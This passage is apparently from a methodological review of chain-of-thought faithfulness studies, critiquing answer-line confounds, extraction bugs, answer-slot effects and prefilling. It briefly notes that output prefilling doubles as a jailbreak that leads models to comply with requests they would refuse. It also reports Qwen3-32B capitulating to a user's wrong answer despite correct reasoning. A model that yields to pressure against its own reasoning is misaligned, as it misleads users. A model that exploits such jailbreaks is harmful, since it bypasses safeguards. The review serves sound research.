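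When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end of the solution to a header above the question, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model followed it 2 per cent of the time, down from 59 per cent. The wording around the number matters too. In *The Readout Shortcut*, a study of small models on GSM8K, Liu (2026) added a wrong number after a complete, correct trace. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model copied it 89 per cent of the time when the text read "the answer is" and 21 per cent when it read "Note:". For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the rates were 88 and 34 per cent.

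Liu also found that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters copied a new wrong number at most 30 per cent of the time, well below Garcia's 59 per cent at a similar size. This may be because Liu left the correct answer in the trace, so the model could choose it over the wrong number. Garcia replaced the correct answer line, so the model had to get the correct answer from the steps.

Garcia calls the answer-line problem "previously undocumented", but part of it was already known. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models tend to ignore correct steps and adopt a wrong result when the reasoning they read contains altered calculation results. They tested models including DeepSeek-R1, which is about 20 times the size of Garcia's largest model. The decline up to 32 billion parameters is therefore a poor basis for assuming that large reasoning models are immune.

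### Two replacement sentences

An experimenter who removes the answer line can leave nothing in its place or add a neutral sentence, called a placeholder, to keep the solution looking complete. Garcia used two placeholders in the main comparisons, neither of which contains a number. One introduces a check with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." The other reads, "The calculation above gives the result."

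They weren't. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the rest of the solution is intact.

| Model | Correct answer line | Verification placeholder | Neutral placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97 | 96 | not given |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 34 | 41 | 90 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 61 | 6 | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 93 | not given | 90 |

Under the verification placeholder, Phi-3-mini's recorded answer was correct on 41 of 100 problems and had only the sign wrong, such as −28 instead of 28, on 58. Qwen 2.5-7B's was correct on 6 of 100 and had only the sign wrong on the other 94. Sign errors therefore account for all but one of the two models' failures.

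The sign errors also produced an odd result in the corruption test. Corrupting the last third of the solution raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 41 to 53 per cent and Qwen 2.5-7B's from 6 to 16. Garcia attributes this to the corruption disrupting the cue that reversed the signs. That may be right, but the paper's corruption rules change numbers, operators and words such as "plus", none of which appear in the placeholder. Changes elsewhere in the solution must have had this effect, and Garcia doesn't identify which.

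Phi-3-mini's 34 per cent accuracy with the original answer line is also strange, because the model had a correct solution ending in the correct answer. Garcia suggests that the explicit answer sometimes overrode the reasoning, but that would have done no harm here because both gave the same answer. A formatting or extraction problem seems more likely. The paper gives no count of sign errors for this condition.

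It is unclear which placeholder Garcia used for the central result on Qwen 2.5-3B. The method section describes simply removing the answer line, one table lists the run under the verification placeholder, and another lists it under the neutral one. The choice matters because it can change the score. In a further check on 500 problems, the same model scored 95 per cent with the answer line and 75, 61 and 70 per cent with three other neutral sentences in its place. On a set of 200 problems with the line removed, it scored 58 per cent. All four scores without the answer line are well below the 96 per cent in the central comparison.

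The loss averaged 26 points across the three neutral replacement sentences, with a spread of 14 points between them. These results suggest that both the missing answer and the replacement text mattered. They don't prove Garcia's stronger claim that losing the answer caused the drop regardless of what replaced it.

Liu found that filler text also affects other small models, but the size and direction of the effect vary. Adding a sentence without numbers after a complete, correct trace lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by 22 points and the Llama model's by 0.4. In another test, Liu cut traces before the answer first appeared and compared results with and without an uninformative closing sentence. The sentence raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 6 to 21 per cent, but the Llama model's only from 18 to 20.

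### The same outputs under two extraction rules

Garcia scored one set of outputs from Qwen 2.5-7B, on 200 problems, in two ways. Strict extraction requires the exact number. Sign-blind extraction, which Garcia calls magnitude correction, compares absolute values:

strict: recorded answer = correct answer

sign-blind: |recorded answer| = |correct answer|

An output of −28 in the pen problem is wrong under the first rule and right under the second. The results, in per cent, were:

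| Measure | Strict | Sign-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the correct answer line | 65.5 | 99.0 |
| Correct, with the answer line removed | 32.0 | 99.0 |
| Correct, with a wrong answer line | 0 | 0 |
| Followed the wrong answer line | 30.0 | 100 |

Removing the answer line lowers the score by 33.5 points under strict extraction but doesn't change it under sign-blind extraction. The model's outputs are the same in both columns, so the drop depends entirely on the extraction rule and isn't good evidence that the model needs the line.

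With the correct answer line, 67 of the 200 recorded answers were sign-reversed, compared with 134 when the line was removed. The difference of 67 answers, or 33.5 per cent of the 200, equals the strict effect. At least 67 problems went from right to wrong under the strict rule, and at most two of those changes could be anything other than a reversed sign.

The sign error was twice as common without the answer line as with it. It was slightly more common still with a wrong answer line, where the gap between 30 and 100 per cent in the last row means that 140 of the 200 answers had the planted number with its sign reversed. Garcia writes that the error "equally affects all conditions", and argues elsewhere that a uniform extraction error would cancel out when one condition is subtracted from another. The second point is correct, but these rates show that the error wasn't uniform.

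Mistral-7B shows a different imbalance. On 500 problems, 108 recorded answers had the wrong sign when the answer line was correct, but ignoring signs increased the number of answers that followed a wrong line by only about 14. Subtracting one condition's result from another's would therefore bias the difference in opposite directions for Qwen and Mistral. The counts are also evidence against Garcia's suggestion that the strong wording of the wrong answer line caused the sign errors. Qwen made these errors on two thirds of the problems when there was no answer line, and Mistral made most of its sign errors when the line was correct.

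Sign-blind extraction is reasonable for GSM8K, where the answers are mostly counts and prices that can't sensibly be negative, but it would be a poor general rule. In Wang and Zhu's alternating sum, the correct answer was −50 and the forced answer was 50, so a sign-blind extractor would mark the wrong answer as correct.

### Where the minus sign came from

Garcia describes the minus sign as an artifact of generation, meaning that the model itself wrote "−260" instead of "260". But if the model wrote its answer as a list item starting with a hyphen, an extractor that looks for an integer at the start of a line could also have read the hyphen as a minus sign. Replacing the answer line could make such list items more common, because the model would have to write its own last line instead of repeating one.

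Both explanations fit the published counts, and the paper reproduces no raw outputs that could settle the question. Garcia lists per-example outputs and extraction details among the contents of the project's code repository, so the question could be checked there. If the extractor misread a hyphen, the model's answer never changed. If the model wrote a true minus sign, the placeholder did change its answer, but the change is weak evidence about its reasoning.

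The same uncertainty affects Qwen 2.5-7B's score of 27 per cent with the neutral placeholder. Garcia gives no count of sign errors for this run, so the paper does not show how many of the failures they explain. Indirect evidence suggests that sign errors explain most of the failures.

On the 300 problems in this comparison, the model got 197 right with the answer line (65.7 per cent) and about 82 with the neutral placeholder (27.3 per cent). On the 200 problems that Garcia scored in two ways, strict accuracy fell from 65.5 to 32.0 per cent, and nearly every failure was a reversed sign. Two such similar drops in the same model probably have the same cause. The 27.3 per cent score is also out of line with the other sizes of Qwen 2.5. With the answer line replaced, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 96 per cent and the 14-billion-parameter model 90.

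The test with the header gives another reason to doubt that the model needed the answer line. There Qwen 2.5-7B read a solution without its last step, below a header containing a wrong answer, and still got 94 per cent right. Garcia cites this test as confirmation that the loss of the answer caused the low baseline. It points the other way, since the model had no correct answer line in that condition either and did very well. (Garcia doesn't state whether the 94 per cent comes from strict or sign-blind extraction.)

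The cause of the low baseline affects how Garcia's later results should be read. Of the 197 problems that the model solved with the answer line, it failed 121 with the placeholder, and Garcia describes these as problems that fail without the explicit answer. If most of these failures were sign errors, the model had worked out the right number. Garcia restricts the rest of the analysis to the 76 problems solved in both versions. Among these, corrupting the last third caused 74 failures with the answer line and 8 with the placeholder. The difference is still striking, but it covers a quarter of the problems, and Garcia selected them using scores that the sign errors had distorted.

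### Results that hold under either rule

Accuracy collapsed after a wrong answer line under both of Garcia's scoring rules. Qwen 2.5-7B got none of the 200 problems right, and Mistral-7B got 2 per cent right. The rate at which Qwen repeated the planted answer is far less certain, because it was 30 per cent under one rule and 100 per cent under the other.

The main result on Qwen 2.5-3B is also fairly reliable, although Garcia doesn't report it under both rules. With a placeholder instead of the answer line, the model scored 96 per cent before the last third was corrupted and 92 per cent after, so sign errors can have affected only a few answers. With the answer line in place, it scored 97 or 98 per cent in every condition except the one where that line was wrong. Qwen 2.5-14B also had high baselines in both versions. On 100 problems, corrupting the last third lowered its score by 17 points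 with the answer line and 2 points with the placeholder.

Answers in words avoid the sign problem. Garcia tested Qwen 2.5-3B on 150 commonsense questions with answers such as "grateful". Accuracy was 82 per cent with the full reasoning, 83 per cent when Garcia corrupted the second-to-last step, and 29 per cent when Garcia corrupted the last step, which states the answer. Deleting the last step reduced accuracy almost as much, to 35 per cent, so the model apparently couldn't recover the expected answer from the earlier steps. Part of the loss could also come from scoring, if the model wrote "thankful" and the extractor accepted only "grateful".

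A test on 100 competition problems showed the same pattern. When Garcia corrupted the last third of each solution, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 69 to 6 per cent if the solutions ended in a boxed answer, and from 54 to 51 per cent if they didn't. Garcia reports this as a 10.9-fold recovery, but that figure isn't comparable with the 19-fold reduction on GSM8K. The 10.9 is the ratio between the shares of accuracy that survived the corruption (94.4 and 8.7 per cent), while the 19 is the ratio between the losses, which here would be 21.

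Two of the claims about larger or newer models have weaker support. One is Garcia's claim that the effect of the answer line on corruption tests vanishes at 32 billion parameters. The paper gives corruption results for that model only with the line replaced, and in that version, sensitivity to the last third was already low at 3 and 14 billion parameters. The claim is plausible because the 32-billion-parameter model doesn't follow a wrong answer line, but Garcia would need the same test with the line in place to show that the effect had vanished.

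Garcia also counts Qwen3-8B in thinking mode as a replication. On 100 problems with the answer line, corrupting the last third of the solution did not lower this model's accuracy. With the line replaced, accuracy fell by 2.7 points. The effect was slightly larger without the answer line, the opposite of the result in Qwen 2.5-3B. A model in thinking mode writes new reasoning before it answers, so it may have solved the problem again and made little use of the corrupted solution.

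Garcia also ran an early-answering test on reasoning that the models wrote themselves. Fewer than 5 per cent of the answers that ended up correct were already correct after the first step, which Garcia takes as evidence that the models work the answer out as they write. This conclusion is plausible for these problems, but the recorded accuracies look too low. With their full reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 56 per cent and Qwen 2.5-7B 49 per cent, while Liu measured 67 per cent on GSM8K for the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same family. Garcia kept only problems with at least four solution steps, which are probably harder, but an extraction error could also have lowered the scores and may have affected the early answers too.

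### Garcia's three controls

Garcia proposes that every corruption study include three controls:

1. Ask the question without any reasoning. If accuracy with the reasoning isn't significantly higher, the model may be answering from the question alone, and the effect of corrupting a step can't be interpreted.
2. Record where the reasoning states the final answer. If it always does so in the same place, repeat the test with that statement replaced.
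3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

The first control excluded one of Garcia's own comparisons. On 60 synthetic problems, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 18 per cent with the reasoning and 8 per cent without it, a difference too small to be significant for a sample of that size. Phi-3-mini passed the control, scoring 80 per cent with the reasoning and 23 per cent without it.

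Those synthetic problems also show why the third control is useful. Their first steps name the quantities in the question, later steps calculate with those names, and the last steps do not restate the answer. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 80 to 3 per cent when Garcia corrupted the first third of the steps, but only to 70 per cent when Garcia corrupted the last third. Because the first third contains the inputs to the calculation and not its result, a more natural interpretation than Garcia's is that Phi-3-mini calculated from the quantities it read, which is what a test of reliance on reasoning is meant to detect. Garcia interprets the results as sensitivity moving to wherever the answer text is.

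All three controls are worth adopting, but none of them would have caught the sign errors. Qwen 2.5-7B passes the first, with 61 per cent against 10, and an experimenter could then follow the second and third and still report that removing the answer line lowers accuracy by 33.5 points. To catch the error, the experimenter would need to compare extraction rules within each condition and read the raw outputs whenever an uncorrupted baseline drops. Testing a second placeholder would also help. If replacing one sentence without a number with another moves accuracy from 6 to 27 per cent, the change is an effect of the sentences and doesn't yet support a conclusion about the reasoning.

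### The claimed re-analysis of the 2023 study

Garcia presents the Qwen 2.5-3B figures from the main comparison a second time, as a re-analysis of Lanham and colleagues' protocol. Garcia concludes that a method in the style of the published one leads to a different conclusion once the experimenter controls for the answer line, but acknowledges not having the 2023 code or data.

The two protocols differ in ways that matter for this conclusion:

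| | Lanham and colleagues | Garcia |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Eight multiple-choice tasks, none of them GSM8K | GSM8K, with numerical answers |
| Reasoning | Written by the tested model | Worked solutions from the dataset |
| Mistake | One sentence, rewritten by a language model | Every eligible step in one third |
| Text after the mistake | The model writes it afresh | Stays as it was |
| Outcome | Agreement with the model's original answer | Accuracy |
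| Model | 175 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |

The fourth row is the most important. In the television example from Lanham and colleagues, the model's new closing line named option C, and the model may well have copied C from it when asked for its final answer. But the model wrote that line itself as it reasoned on from the mistake, so copying it would pass on the mistake's effect. In Garcia's test, the experimenter writes the wrong answer line, so a model that copies it may not have used the reasoning at all.

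The confound could still affect the 2023 mistake test when the altered sentence is the last one, because the model then has little or nothing left to rewrite. Lanham and colleagues explain in a footnote that they didn't paraphrase whole traces because the model almost always states its answer in the final steps, and would "trivially" give the same answer again. They compared tasks and model sizes, and didn't conclude that the computation happens in the last steps, which is the conclusion Garcia's re-analysis overturns.

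Garcia's finding is more directly relevant to their early-answering curves, where the complete trace usually includes an answer line and the cut traces usually don't. One of Garcia's smaller experiments suggests how much the line might contribute. It gave Qwen 2.5-3B correct solutions to 100 problems, one step at a time. The model's accuracy was 2 per cent with no steps, 5, 27, 53 and 77 per cent after one, two, three and four steps, and 99 per cent with the complete solution. Most of the gain came by the fourth step, although in the shortest solutions that step may already have been the answer line. No one has published an equivalent test of the 175-billion-parameter model of 2023 with the answer line removed.

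## When the answer slot and the written reasoning disagree

Many forced answers are read from a single position in the text, the answer slot, where the next token has to begin the answer. Lanham and colleagues and Boppana and colleagues both read an option letter there. The same model may write a different answer in an ordinary reply, and its reasoning may support either answer. Some of these mismatches are errors in reading the answer, and experimenters should remove them. In others, the answer really doesn't follow from the reasoning, and experimenters should keep these because a faithfulness test ought to find them.

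### First tokens and written answers

Benchmarks such as MMLU have long scored multiple-choice questions by first-token probability, taking the likeliest option letter at the start of the reply as the answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this shortcut with what six chat models from 2023 actually wrote. They recorded the top letter, let the model write its whole reply, and used a trained classifier to decide which option the reply chose. These are the results on MMLU, in per cent:

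| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

Most of the disagreement doesn't show up in the accuracy columns. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the two methods give nearly the same accuracy but different answers on one question in ten. A flip test compares individual answers, so the mismatch rate affects it more than accuracy does. Suppose an experimenter took the original answer from the written reply, but used the first token to get the answer after cutting the reasoning. At Llama 2 7B's mismatch rate, about half the questions would show a false flip even if the cut removed nothing.

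Mismatches arise because a chat model often doesn't begin its reply with an answer letter. If a model puts 97 per cent of its probability on "Sure", 0.6 per cent on C and 0.4 per cent on B, the first-token method records C, the more probable letter, though the reply may continue "Sure! The answer is B." The method also records a letter when a model refuses to answer, as Llama 2 7B did on every MMLU question about moral scenarios.

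Errors in reading the written replies are unlikely to explain much of this mismatch. On a second set of questions, 414 items from US opinion surveys, the trained classifier agreed with human labels 99 per cent of the time. Simple string matching agreed with them only 55 per cent of the time, so it could have produced a large mismatch by itself.

Wang and colleagues also varied the instructions on the survey questions. Asking the model to start with a single letter, rather than just to select an option, reduced the mismatch for five of the six models. Showing a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" raised it again for five of the six. With that sample, the first-token method recorded C for Llama 2 70B about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent under the single-letter instruction, while the written answers were spread more evenly. When the sample ended in "A/B/C" instead,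 both the first-token and the written answers moved away from C towards A and B, so the prompt affects written answers too.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, found that written answers were also more robust to typos and reordered options in the three models where the two methods often disagreed. Written answers had no such advantage in Mistral 7B v0.2, where the methods rarely disagreed.

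### Writing the start of the reply for the model

One remedy is to write the first words of the model's reply so that an option letter is the natural next token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The paper distinguishes two ways the first token can mislead. In misalignment, the most probable first token isn't an option letter, as with "Sure". In misinterpretation, it is a letter used as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C", which the first-token method would record as A.

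The standard prefix is "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". Over 14 benchmarks, it raised first-token accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points for Ministral-8B and 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B, with the other models in between. Without the prefix, Gemma-2-9B started every reply with "The". When the prefix was added, its most probable token was a valid letter on 99.2 per cent of MMLU questions. Phi-4 improved too, but only from 10.7 to 41.2 per cent. On a set of questions about social situations, Ministral-8B fell from 94.3 to 71.5 per cent.

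Cappelletti and colleagues measure misinterpretation only indirectly, through the variety of tokens that follow a valid letter. Their figures for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU imply about 42 different second tokens without the prefix and about 5 with it. This drop is consistent with the model switching from sentences that happen to begin with "A" to plain answers.

Ten wordings of the prefix mostly gave similar accuracy, though the published table contains an error. For Zephyr-7B on a reading test, it lists 87.3 per cent with the standard prefix and an average of 73.4 per cent across all ten wordings, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. Because the standard prefix is one of the ten, a gap that large would require a standard deviation of at least 4.6 points. Phi-4's results on the same test show a gap of nearly the same size in the opposite direction, which suggests that some of the two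 models' figures are swapped.

The gains are a good reason to use the prefix in benchmark scoring, where the aim is to find out what the model knows and higher accuracy against an answer key means that the method has recovered more of it. A faithfulness test needs the answer that the model would give based on this particular trace, which is not in any answer key. Cappelletti and colleagues compared the overall accuracy of prefixed letters with that of written answers, but did not report how often the two agreed on the same question. The Mistral figures above show how much the two can disagree even when their accuracies are similar.

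The prefix also prevents the model from replying with anything but an answer. A model that would have started its reply with "The" may have been about to calculate something. In one comparison, prefixed letters were noticeably less accurate than written answers on MathQA and ARC Challenge, which call for more reasoning. Safety researchers already knew the technique as an attack, in which the opening words of a reply lead a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The prefix can similarly make a model give a letter before it has worked out the answer.

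In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the Tamil film *Puratchikkaaran* came out. Without extended thinking, the model replied every time that it had no specific information. When they began its reply with "Puratchikkaaran was released in", the model gave 2013, 2014, 2007, 2008 and 2013 in five attempts. An early-answering test would record each of those years as the model's current answer.

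Using the same prefix after the cut and complete traces doesn't necessarily cancel the prefix's effect. The prefix usually has little effect on the output after a complete trace, because the model is already about to answer, but it can have a large effect after an early cut, when the model might otherwise have continued reasoning.

### "Answer:" and "Guess:"

The wording of the slot also changes how confident a model appears, even when the answer is fixed. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took short answers that five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had written and measured the probability of the same words in different contexts. They define token confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

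The experiment combined four versions of the user's text with two words at the start of the reply. The table gives mean confidence over four question sets.

| User's text | Reply starts "Answer:" | Reply starts "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Asks for a short guess | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Asks for a guess in a set format | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Asks for a guess and its probability in a set format | 0.612 | 0.732 |

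Changing one word in the slot raised confidence by between 0.02 and 0.12. Changing the instruction had a much larger effect. With "Answer:" in the slot, asking for a short guess raised confidence from 0.185 to 0.562. A study that treats an answer as settled once its probability reaches 0.7 could therefore accept an answer with one slot wording and reject it with another.

The slot can also change which answers look more reliable. With the question alone, "Guess:" raised the chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one from 54.9 to 61.1 per cent. With the short-guess instruction, the slot word barely changed that chance.

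The highest figure in the table has an advantage because the models wrote the answers in that same context. When Kim and Kang compared these answers with ones the same models had produced under the short-guess instruction, the original answers scored 0.187 higher in the context where they were written and about the same in a neutral one. The models also answered without reasoning first, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect after a long trace.

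### A correct trace followed by a wrong answer

In the studies so far, the answer slot disagreed with the model's written answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, instead looked for cases where the written answer disagrees with the reasoning before it. They asked a model a question and then challenged its answer eight times without new evidence. The challenges included "Are you sure?", an appeal to what most people think, and suggestions of a specific wrong answer. Their order varied, and the model saw the whole conversation each time.

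In one example, the question asks where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, and the correct option is C. After the follow-up "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B's reasoning trace ends with "The answer is C," but its reply gives D. Li and colleagues call this unfaithful capitulation.

To find such cases, they used Qwen3-32B as a judge. It read only the trace, cut to 6,000 characters, and the list of valid letters. It returned the letter that the reasoning concluded, or N if there was no clear conclusion. The judge saw neither the question nor the correct answer, so it couldn't solve the problem itself. A separate grader marked the final answer. For questions that the model answered correctly at first and wrongly later, the main statistic is how often the trace at the first wrong answer still concluded the correct option.

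On 700 general-knowledge questions, the figure was 50.7 per cent with Qwen3-32B's thinking mode on and 12.8 per cent with it off, a difference of 38 points. The percentages correspond to these counts:

| First wrong answers | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Trace still concluded the correct option | 34 | 23 |
| Trace did not | 33 | 156 |
| Total | 67 | 179 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a separate reasoning channel causes the gap between trace and answer. Their counts support only the weaker claim that thinking mode mainly made the model more resistant to pressure, which left mismatches as a larger share of the remaining errors. Thinking mode added 11 mismatches, where the trace was correct but the answer was wrong, and removed 123 wrong answers whose trace didn't support the correct option either. If mismatches had stayed at 23, their share of errors would still have risen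 from 12.8 to 41 per cent (23 of 56) because the other errors became rarer. The pattern was the same on MMLU-Pro, where mismatches were 20 of 40 errors with thinking on and 12 of 82 with it off.

The two modes may also differ in how easy they are to judge. With thinking off, there is no separate trace, and the paper doesn't specify what the judge read instead. If it read the visible reply, that text would normally have included the final answer, so the two would seldom differ. Gemma-4-31B, which wrote its reasoning and answer in the same reply, also had low rates of 19 and 22 per cent, though from only 21 and 9 errors.

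GPT-4o, given the same shortened traces, chose the same letter as the original judge in 86 of 100 mismatch cases, found no clear conclusion in 13 and chose a different letter in one. The original judge is therefore unlikely to have often misread the text it was given. But if the shortening removed the end of a long trace, both judges could have missed a late change of answer. This is a real possibility because Li and colleagues report that wrong options suggested by the user tend to appear late in the traces.

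They also tried to repair the mismatches by regenerating the answer to match the letter the judge had found in the trace. On the general-knowledge questions, this corrected 13 per cent of the regenerated answers and turned 56 per cent from right to wrong. They attribute the harm to the user's wrong option, which also appears in the trace. Another possible reason is that the trace can give a wrong letter when the final answer is correct, so matching the trace makes the answer wrong.

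### What the 84 per cent measures

Li and colleagues also report that the answer slot was already correct in 84 per cent of mismatch cases. They took the text up to the end of the trace, added a short answer prefix, and checked which option letter was most probable as the next token. They describe the probe as covering 12,600 replies, but the percentage comes from 67 of 80 mismatch cases, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 74 to 90 per cent. The correct letter had an average probability of 0.82.

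The 84 per cent is the accuracy of the forced answer in 80 cases selected because the model's actual answer was wrong. An experimenter who used only the forced answer would have counted 67 of them as correct and missed the hidden flip in each, although the user had received a wrong answer every time. The forced answer shows what the trace makes likely in that slot, which can differ from how the model will finish its reply.

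A model chooses each token directly from its next-token probabilities, so there is no stage in between at which the correct letter could be overridden. This rules out the override that Li and colleagues infer between the slot and the written answer. When the slot favours the correct letter but the model writes another, either the text before the letter was different or the model randomly drew a less likely letter. Different preceding text explains little, since the correct letter still ranked first in 86 per cent of cases when Li and colleagues used the text the model had written itself.

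Random sampling is therefore a plausible explanation for these cases. A letter with a probability of 0.82 is not chosen 18 per cent of the time, and the 80 cases include only replies where the final answer was wrong. Even where the trace and the answer were both correct, the right letter had an average probability of 0.96. Sampling at that probability would produce about four wrong letters in every hundred replies, and the study would classify them as capitulation. The paper mentions random seeds but gives no sampling temperature, so we can't tell from its figures how many cases arose this way.

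Two results suggest that chance isn't the whole explanation. The mismatches were concentrated in rounds where the user named a wrong option, which points to an influence from the conversation. They also persisted when the researchers removed the options and asked for short written answers, which would have eliminated any artefact of option letters. In that version, the trace still supported the correct answer in 55 per cent of first errors.

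### Reasoning that is right until the final yes or no

Arcuschin and colleagues found mismatches without forcing an answer or putting pressure on the model. They gave models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", and collected ten replies to each question. The correct answer is yes for exactly one question in each pair. They classed a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors went in the direction the model favoured for that type of question.

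In some of these pairs, the model reasoned the same way both times but failed to reverse its yes or no answer. They call this answer flipping. The mismatch is between the reasoning and the answer within a single reply, unlike the answer flips that early-answering tests count. In their main example, they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether one place in Syria lies further south than another, then swapped the places. It answered one version correctly eight times out of ten and the other only three times out of ten. They report that in the seven wrong replies to the second version, the reasoning was correct up to the final word.

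The printed reply doesn't fit that description. In it, the model concludes that Deir Huwayt is south of Qabu Shamsiyah and ends with "NO". According to the reply's label, the question was whether Qabu Shamsiyah is south of Deir Huwayt, so "NO" follows from the reasoning. The answer contradicts the reasoning only if the model was asked whether Deir Huwayt is south of Qabu Shamsiyah. Either the label is wrong or the example shows a factual error.

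The detailed results report answer flipping as a share of each model's unfaithful pairs: 93.7 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.7 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Only 1.84 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pairs were unfaithful, so its rate over all pairs is about 1.7 per cent. For GPT-4o-mini it is about 9 per cent. The main text calls answer flipping one of the less common patterns, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. The researchers acknowledge that judges agreed only moderately on such fine categories.

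The recorded yes and no answers are more dependable. The judge was told to record the answer as stated and not to resolve contradictions, and a stronger judge agreed with it on 99.3 per cent of replies in a check on three models. When a reply argues for yes but ends in no, the model wrote that "no" itself, so the extractor didn't cause the mismatch.

### Telling a readout error from a real failure

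The mismatches in *My Answer is C* are mostly readout errors. The first-token method recorded a letter that the model had not written, and reading the whole reply fixes this. But when a model's own final answer contradicts its finished reasoning, correcting the answer to match the reasoning would make the model look more faithful than it is.

The simplest way to separate chance from a stable failure is to keep the trace fixed and have the model write its final answer many times. If a trace that concludes C leads to D in 2 replies out of 100, the original D was probably due to chance. If it leads to D in 70, the model's answer regularly departs from the reasoning. Li and colleagues report no such test. The seven wrong replies out of ten from Gemini 1.5 Pro are better evidence of a stable pattern, although each reply had its own trace.

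A real failure should also persist when a tester reorders the options, asks for the answer in words, or replaces "Answer:" with "Guess:". A disagreement caused by a preference for a letter or a slot word should disappear under at least one of these changes.

The trace needs as much scrutiny as the answer. *Beg to Differ* (2025), a study of reasoning in several languages, counts a trace as failing to support an answer if it points to a different answer or reaches no conclusion. A test for contradiction should separate these cases, because an inconclusive trace doesn't contradict any answer. Similar wording also doesn't show that two traces support the same answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, though not GPT-4o, reached opposite answers to the same question through very similar reasoning. But replacing "north" with "south" in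 one sentence can justify the opposite answer while barely changing the rest of the text.

Even a clear contradiction doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studied corrupted traces that lead to a wrong result but are followed by a correct final answer. To test whether the model discards the trace and solves the problem again, the researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted trace. Correct answers still appeared, especially in larger models. In the pen problem, a model that reads "Three boxes of 12 pens hold 37 pens" can find the mistake from that sentence alone. Its answer of 28 would then contradict the trace's conclusion but still depend on the trace's content.

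## Parser bugs, missing answers and the arithmetic of false flips

When an answer contradicts its reasoning, the experimenter first has to check that the extractor read the answer correctly. Even a very short program can misread answers in ways that are easy to miss. Wang and Zhu's first extractor, for example, had a punctuation bug. They corrected it and published a count of the answers it had affected.

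### A brace followed by a full stop

Their answer prompt opens a box, so the output usually ends in a closing brace and sometimes in a full stop. The program has to remove both before it compares answers. The original version removed any braces from the end of the text and then any full stops. The corrected version removes both characters in whatever order they come. For an answer of 28, the two versions give these results:

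| Output | Original version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| `28}` | `28` | `28` |
| `28.` | `28` | `28` |
| `28.}` | `28` | `28` |
| `28}.` | `28}` | `28` |

Only the last row differs, because the full stop still follows the brace when the program tries to remove braces, so the brace stays. If the same program had read the earlier answer correctly, it would record a flip even though both answers are 28.

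The corrected version has a weakness too, because it removes every closing brace at the end, including one that belongs to the answer, so `\frac{1}{2}` would become `\frac{1}{2`. Test cases for an extractor should include answers that end in a brace.

Wang and Zhu report that the correction changed 90 evaluations. Their appendix lists 12 for Qwen3-32B with thinking off, 9 for Qwen3-8B with thinking on, 11 for Qwen3-8B with thinking off, and 24 for GPT-OSS-120B. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on, it gives "~170 extrapolated from pilot". These five figures add up to about 226, which is more than the 90 reported.

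The 90 probably includes only the observed cases. The first four counts add to 56, which leaves 34 for the fifth configuration. The appendix also gives a range of 12 to 34 per model, and 170 is five times 34. These numbers fit if the pilot covered 100 of the 500 problems, except that the counts of 9 and 11 fall below the stated range.

With nine cuts on each of 500 problems, each configuration has 4,500 forced answers. The bug affected 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of them in four configurations and an estimated 3.8 per cent in the fifth, which supplies most of the paper's headline figures. Even 3.8 per cent is small compared with the gap of 54 percentage points between free and forced answers. But the same bug could have produced the whole result in a study looking for a 3-point difference between models.

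### A token limit that made thinking look helpful

Sometimes the output contains no answer because the model ran out of tokens. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Heejin Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Jo tried five system prompts, each with thinking on and off, and collected 21 replies for each combination, 20 of them sampled.

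The first run limited replies to 1,024 tokens. With thinking on, the share of sampled replies that recommended walking ranged from 45 to 95 per cent across the system prompts, which suggested that thinking helped. But 35 of the 105 thinking-mode replies had no recorded answer. Jo read them and found that the limit had cut off 31 mid-reasoning, while the other four made no recommendation. Jo then repeated the thinking-mode runs with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and no reply reached the limit. The share that recommended walking rose to between 85 and 100 per cent, the same range as with thinking off.

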